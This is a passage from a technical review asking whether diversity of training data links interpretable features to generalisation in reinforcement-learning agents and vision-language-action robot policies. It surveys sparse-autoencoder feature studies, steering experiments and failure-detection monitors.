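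More diversity of the right kind can fix a similar problem in agents. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The paper measured only behaviour, so it is unknown whether the agent's features also became clearer.

No one seems to have repeated Hilton and colleagues' main experiment since 2020. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines attention and internal representations in five CoinRun agents, including one trained with PPO and one with DQN. But all five trained on 10 levels, so the paper compares learning methods and doesn't test the effect of the diversity of training levels.

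### Does diversity cause both?

Hilton and colleagues found that agents trained on more levels generalised better and had more interpretable features. They think the diversity of training levels leads to generalisation, which in turn leads to interpretable features. But diversity could also produce both separately, without either affecting the other.

The averages in their results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Across the seven training set sizes, the interpretability score correlates almost equally with completion of new levels (0.91) and with the logarithm of the number of training levels (0.93).

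Comparing agents in pairs trained on the same number of levels is more informative, because it keeps diversity constant. If generalisation itself makes features interpretable, the agent that completed more new levels should usually have the higher interpretability score. This was true in only three of the seven pairs. The result does not support a direct link, but the evidence is weak because most pairs differed very little in completion and the scores were noisy.

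Filan's study also includes a test that kept the number of levels the same. One network was also trained on images designed to trick it into predicting a high reward, with 0 as the correct answer. It then almost always predicted a reward close to 0 for random pixels, so it was more robust in one respect. But the distance to the coin was harder to read from its activations, with a best probe error of 1.22, compared with 0.86 without this training. This network also had a higher error on ordinary frames, which may explain the difference.

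There is also some evidence that interpretable features help agents generalise. The DARLA paper compared encoders trained on the same images and found that agents tended to transfer better when their encoders separated the factors of a scene more clearly. Differences in the diversity of the training images cannot explain this correlation, but other differences between the encoders might.

#### Many tasks instead of many levels

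The clearest theoretical case for diversity as a cause concerns the number of tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a system that receives noisy measurements of a hidden point with $D$ coordinates, which could stand for a fruit's ripeness and calorie content, for example. The system must answer several yes-or-no questions at the same time, each about which side of a different boundary the point is on.

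Suppose question $i$ asks whether the point lies beyond distance $b_i$ in direction $c_i$, where $c_i$ has length 1. After $t$ measurements with noise of size $\sigma$, the best estimate of the point is their average, $\mu$. The correct probability of "yes" is then

$$\hat{Y}_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i \cdot \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rearranging gives

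$$c_i \cdot \mu = b_i + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat{Y}_i).$$

Each answer therefore shows how far $\mu$ is from one boundary. With at least $D$ questions in sufficiently different directions, these distances determine all of $\mu$'s coordinates. If $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1 and the system gives an 84% chance that the first coordinate is positive and a 16% chance that the second is, its estimate must be close to (0.1, −0.1). Any system that answers all the questions correctly must therefore contain this estimate. The argument requires noise because without it the answers would be 100% and 0%, which show only the signs of the coordinates.

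Vafidis and colleagues also prove that, with the usual output functions, a linear formula can approximately recover the coordinates from the system's internal state. When they trained recurrent neural networks on enough questions, such formulas also recovered the coordinates out of distribution. With many more questions than coordinates, the networks represented the coordinates in nearly independent directions.

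In this setting, more varied tasks produce both readable factors and generalisation. But the study measures generalisation by how well the factors can be read in new conditions, so the two are closely related by definition. A person looking at individual neurons might not recognise the factors, because the neurons mix them. The theorem also does not apply directly to CoinRun, where an agent has a single task in many layouts instead of many questions about each scene.

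#### Changing generalisation without changing the levels

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tests whether a simpler policy can generalise better. Its method limits how many parts of the game's state a policy depends on, and the policy's attention can then show which parts those are. The method greatly improved performance on unseen levels of the Procgen game Dodgeball, where the right action depends on relatively few things, but helped much less in Maze, where much more of the layout matters.

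A sparse policy is usually easier to inspect, though it is not necessarily interpretable. The result therefore suggests that some of the correlation between interpretability and generalisation could come from simplicity, at least in tasks with a simple solution.

OpenAI narrowed the generalisation gap in CoinRun without adding levels, using techniques such as altering the training images. These techniques could help test Hilton and colleagues' explanation more directly. Researchers could train agents with and without them on the same 1,000 levels, then score the agents' features without knowing which agent was which. The agents that generalise better should score higher if generalisation makes features interpretable, but about the same if diversity produces generalisation and interpretability separately. To measure interpretability alone, the scorers would have to give full credit to a feature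 that clearly detects an irrelevant object.

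## Can reading a trained policy's internal features tell us how it will behave in a new setting?

Interpretable features would be most useful if they showed what an agent will do in a new setting. Evidence about a feature can support three kinds of claim. The weakest is that the feature correlates with an event, such as a robot closing its gripper. Saliency maps offer little more than this, which is why they did not reveal the shortcut in Pong. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes behaviour, as when Hilton and colleagues edited a CoinRun agent's weights and it started hitting buzzsaws. The strongest is that the feature predicts whether the agent will succeed in an unseen setting.

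Most of the recent evidence comes from large robot policies. These are not designed to be interpretable, so researchers have to look for interpretable features inside them.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on robot demonstrations.

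VLAs produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, outputs each movement as seven tokens, the units a language model uses for text. Each token selects one of 256 values. In π0.5, a backbone processes the images and instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert gradually refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements.

Success on familiar tasks is a poor predictor of how these models will handle small changes. π0.5 succeeds in about 90% of attempts at simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. But *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites tests in which moving the objects slightly reduced π0.5's success rate to at most 38%, and OpenVLA's to zero.

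### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number in a VLA's activations usually contributes to many features at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $u_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

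$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of $2.8\lambda$, or twice the third direction, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. Training therefore favours the description with one active feature. If that feature is active whenever the arm moves down, a person might name it "arm moving down".

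Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. Neither approach needs labels, so people must work out afterwards what the features mean.

### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable. Because an interpretable feature can still be specific to one kitchen, they also asked how many features were general.

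A simple classifier, trained on 30 hand-labelled features for each dataset, sorted the rest into general and memorised features. It used four measures, including the share of episodes in which a feature was active and how often it switched on. General features tend to appear briefly in many episodes, while memorised ones stay active through much of a few similar episodes.

| Model and training data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
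|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, 40 LIBERO tasks | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, varied real scenes (DROID) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

The general features mostly tracked stages of handling an object. One feature activated when the robot grasped an object and again when the robot put it down, so it activated twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active while the robot carried something.

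Features tended to be more general when the training data was more varied, as the diversity hypothesis would predict. However, each dataset had its own classifier, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. A classifier can also count a feature as memorised simply because it tracks a rare event.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) argues that the high rate of memorisation comes from Swann and colleagues' method, which averages the activations for all the image patches and words in a frame before training the autoencoders. Ahmed and colleagues' system, MIND, keeps these activations separate. It names a feature after a concept from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must then pass the same test in new episodes.

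In OpenVLA, depending on the set of tasks, the names given to 15 to 31 features for decisions and 13 to 28 features for the state of the scene still applied from new starting positions. Some names also applied on a task that MIND had not used. No individual neurons or random directions received names.

These results show that some features keep their meaning, but they do not contradict Swann and colleagues' count. Even 59 features would be only about 0.4% of the 16,384 in each of MIND's dictionaries for OpenVLA, close to the share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The remaining features are not necessarily memorised, because they may track something missing from MIND's list.

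### What happens when researchers change a feature?

Steering changes a feature's strength while the robot works, to test whether the feature affects behaviour. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that normally precedes a grasp, π0.5 moved its gripper above the object and hovered there. Strengthening the carrying feature made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where it once pushed a basket out of the way. Each feature had these effects in three simulated tasks, but many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

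Ahmed and colleagues tested steering more systematically by holding one feature at a high value throughout an attempt. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 directions of movement. Other features and random directions had almost no effect. These tests used the task that MIND had not used, but OpenVLA had trained on it.

In π0.5, the features had the opposite effect. One was active when the robot was about to move forwards along the x-axis, but strengthening it reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Directions fitted to labelled examples were also reversed, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes movement. The feature's name correctly described when it was active, but would have misled anyone using it to steer the robot.

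Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for important features without inspecting them one by one. Their method has three steps:

1. It finds key moments in the path of the robot's gripper and groups similar moments into events, such as grasps and releases.
2. It ranks features by how sharply their activity changes around these events.
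3. It sets one highly ranked feature at a time to zero and measures how often the robot still succeeds.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO tasks.

| Part of the model | No change | Event-related features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

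In OpenVLA, the events clearly helped identify features that matter. In the action expert, removing any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, which shows that the robot needs the feature but doesn't show what the feature represents.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether these features were specific to one task. Suppressing features chosen for one task reduced OpenVLA's success by 17.8 percentage points on that task and by 17.3 on a different one. For π0.5, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The most influential features therefore seem to recur across tasks, even if most features in the dictionary do not.

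Steering can also change how a robot does a task without making it fail. Strengthening either of two features in the action expert made π0.5 lift a bowl 6 or 7 cm higher, and it completed all 50 attempts. One of these features came from the random sample rather than the ranking.

### Replaying one task's activations in another

Grant and colleagues replaced whole sets of activations instead of single features. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them when the model was given a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

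The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm running π0.5. When they inserted activations recorded during one task, the arm did that task instead of the requested one in all 26 attempts for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when they swapped the two tasks. They then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

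Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why they fail when objects move. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the inserted activations came from the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the model has nearly finished computing the movement. Inserting them is close to replaying a recorded movement, which would also go to the object's old position. Without the insertion, the same policy went to the new position.

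Their instruction tests show more clearly that a model can contain readable information without using it. A linear probe identified the type of instruction from a model's late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Detecting and explaining failures with MIND

MIND uses its named features to monitor a robot as it works. For each feature, it records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. If $z$ is the list of all these numbers, the failure score is

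$$s = w \cdot z + w_0.$$

MIND learns the weights $w$ from successful and failed attempts and raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a sum, each feature's contribution is easy to calculate. Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −2 and is active in 60% of recent frames in a normal attempt. If it has not been active at all, it adds 1.2 to the score.

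A language model then turns the largest contributions into a short explanation. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND can report that the policy closed the gripper too early. A video would show the gripper missing the bowl but not whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position.

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that used all the activations, none of them named. They report the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

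| Policy and tasks | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated tasks with displaced objects | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

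The OpenVLA and π0.5 results in simulation are impressive, and they come from attempts not used to train MIND. But MIND was trained on failures in the same kinds of scene, and it usually detected failures after they had begun, with a median delay of 10 steps for π0.5 and 17 to 28 for OpenVLA. The LingBot-VLA results are closer to a prediction because the monitors used only the opening frames, but their scores were much lower.

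On the real arm, the results for both monitors in the table were too uncertain to show that either did better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little for a monitor to detect.

The explanations were less accurate than the alarms. They identified the correct type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, about a third of cases for π0.5 in simulation, and 3 of 8 cases for the pot and lid. A simple rule using the same information did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues say this is because the list of concepts does not cover the stages that distinguish one failure from another.

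### What do navigation models rely on?

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), Makowski, Gode and colleagues studied four models that follow instructions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". They blurred parts of the images, removed or replaced words, and blurred the earlier images that the models keep as memory. They then measured how much the planned route changed.

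All four models responded to changes in each kind of input. People had marked the parts of each image that should matter for the next decision, and 48% to 66% of the most influential 1% of pixels fell inside these areas. The models were therefore also sensitive to much that people considered irrelevant, though people may not have marked everything that matters.

The researchers also let the models navigate with part of their memory blurred, starting with the oldest images. The table gives their success rates.

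| Model | No images blurred | 50% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| DualVLN | 49% | 44% | 22% |
| AwareVLN | 58% | 49% | 16% |
| NaVILA | 50% | 49% | 14% |

A model's sensitivity at individual steps did not predict how much its success rate fell. Blurring the memory had relatively little effect on AwareVLN's individual decisions, but its success rate fell the most. CorrectNav's fell the least, although its decisions changed substantially. A model can often recover from a changed decision, and single-step measurements don't capture that recovery.

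#### Moving an activation vector from simulation to the real world

AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a movement. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a simulated fisheye camera like the one on the researchers' robot. To make it reason more often, Makowski and colleagues calculated the difference between its average activations with and without reasoning:

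$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no reasoning}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha d.$$

They collected these activations in simulation with the usual camera. Adding $d$ at strength $\alpha = 2$ raised the rate of reasoning with the fisheye camera to 90%, while adding a random vector had no such effect.

They then used the vector on a real robot in eight scenes, without further training. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which would correspond to 16 and 32 successes in 43 attempts. However, the researchers applied the vector only after an operator had seen the robot fail, so the second figure includes every attempt that succeeded without it and could not have been lower than the first. The robot may also have recovered in some cases just because it had another chance, and the researchers do not report a comparison with a random vector or an unassisted second try. The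 experiment shows that a vector from simulation can be useful in the real world, but not how much of the improvement it caused.

### Do the features depend on the dictionary?

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different features. Jin and colleagues trained several from different random starting points and found that at most two of the five highest-ranked features matched between any pair. Ahmed and colleagues, however, found that two dictionaries for OpenVLA shared over 80% of their named features. Features that pass a strict naming test may be more stable, whereas small differences in score can change which five rank highest. The effects of removing features were more consistent than the features themselves. Across three autoencoders, removing top features from π0.5's action expert reduced success by 67 to 89 percentage points.

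A dictionary can also leave out information that matters. At one of OpenVLA's middle layers, Jin and colleagues' autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction reduced success from 68% to zero. Small reconstruction errors can change which token OpenVLA selects, and these mistakes build up. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time in the same test.

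Averaging adds to this problem. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with autoencoder reconstructions, the policy succeeded 81% of the time if the autoencoder handled each action token separately and 3% if it averaged them. This does not invalidate Swann and colleagues' steering results, because they added a direction to the original activations instead of replacing them.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) raises the further objection that some quantities do not fit along a single direction. An ordinary autoencoder may divide a robot gripper's position among many features, each covering a small region. The paper's alternative describes each feature with a block of three numbers instead of one.

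The paper tests both methods on the VLA MolmoAct2 by changing features to redirect its reach towards another object. In new scenes, changing an average of 2.15 blocks related to the object's name reproduced 84% of the effect of swapping the full activations, while changing 3.50 ordinary features reproduced 82%. For visual features, the ordinary autoencoder reproduced 97%, compared with 85% for blocks. Blocks may be easier to read, but they do not make the description shorter, because 2.15 blocks contain more than six numbers.

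### Do simpler methods work as well?

The monitor that used all the activations detected failures about as well as MIND, so feature names were not necessary for detection. Feature names can help explain an alarm, but so far the explanations are often wrong about the type of failure.

Steering also works without a sparse autoencoder. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, directions fitted to labelled examples controlled OpenVLA about as well as MIND's features. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, also studies features that a linear formula can separate. The main argument for an autoencoder is that it can find features nobody thought to label, but MIND can name only the features on its list.

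Jin and colleagues compared their features with other directions by shifting π0.5's activations by the same amount along each. Success fell from 99% to 77% with the autoencoder's features, to 79.5% with directions from principal component analysis, and to 89% with random directions. The autoencoder therefore had little advantage over principal component analysis. In OpenVLA, none of these changes had a clear effect at the strength tested.

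*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers policies without using named features. It records activations from 15 attempts at a task, then strengthens patterns common in successes and uncommon in failures. COAST raised average success by over 20 percentage points in simulation and over 40 on real robots, and did better than steering with a sparse autoencoder. This is further evidence that researchers can improve a policy without interpreting its features, though the simulated tests used only unseen arrangements of the same tasks. Patterns linked to failure were often similar across tasks, while those linked to success were mostly specific to one task.

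### Which studies predict success in an unseen setting?

The studies differ in which of the three claims they support.

| Study | Correlates with events | Changes behaviour | Predicts success in an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for a few features in simulation | Not tested |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in simulation and on one real arm | Not tested |
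| Grant and colleagues | Yes | Yes, mainly with whole sets of activations | Not tested |
| Ahmed and colleagues (MIND) | Yes, in new episodes | Yes in OpenVLA, but reversed in π0.5 | Partly: detects failures in new attempts, usually after they begin |
| Makowski and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in simulation and real scenes | No: sensitivity did not predict robustness |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | Yes | Yes, in new scenes | Not tested |
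| Miao and colleagues (COAST) | With success, but without named features | Yes, in unseen arrangements | Not tested: improves success without forecasting it |

Swann and colleagues come closest to proposing a forecast, suggesting that the share of a policy's features that are general could indicate, without robot trials, how well it will generalise. As they trained π0.5 for longer on DROID, their classifier's median probability that a feature was general fell slightly, from 0.190 to about 0.180. It was 0.206 for a version trained with a method meant to preserve the backbone's knowledge. They did not compare these numbers with the policies' success in new scenes, and they acknowledge that the idea needs a more rigorous test.

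Such a test is feasible with existing tools. Researchers could take several policies that do equally well on the original LIBERO tasks, score their features, and use the scores to predict which policies will fail when the objects move, before running them. They would also need to predict the failures from simpler information, such as the variety of the training data, to see whether reading the features improves the predictions.
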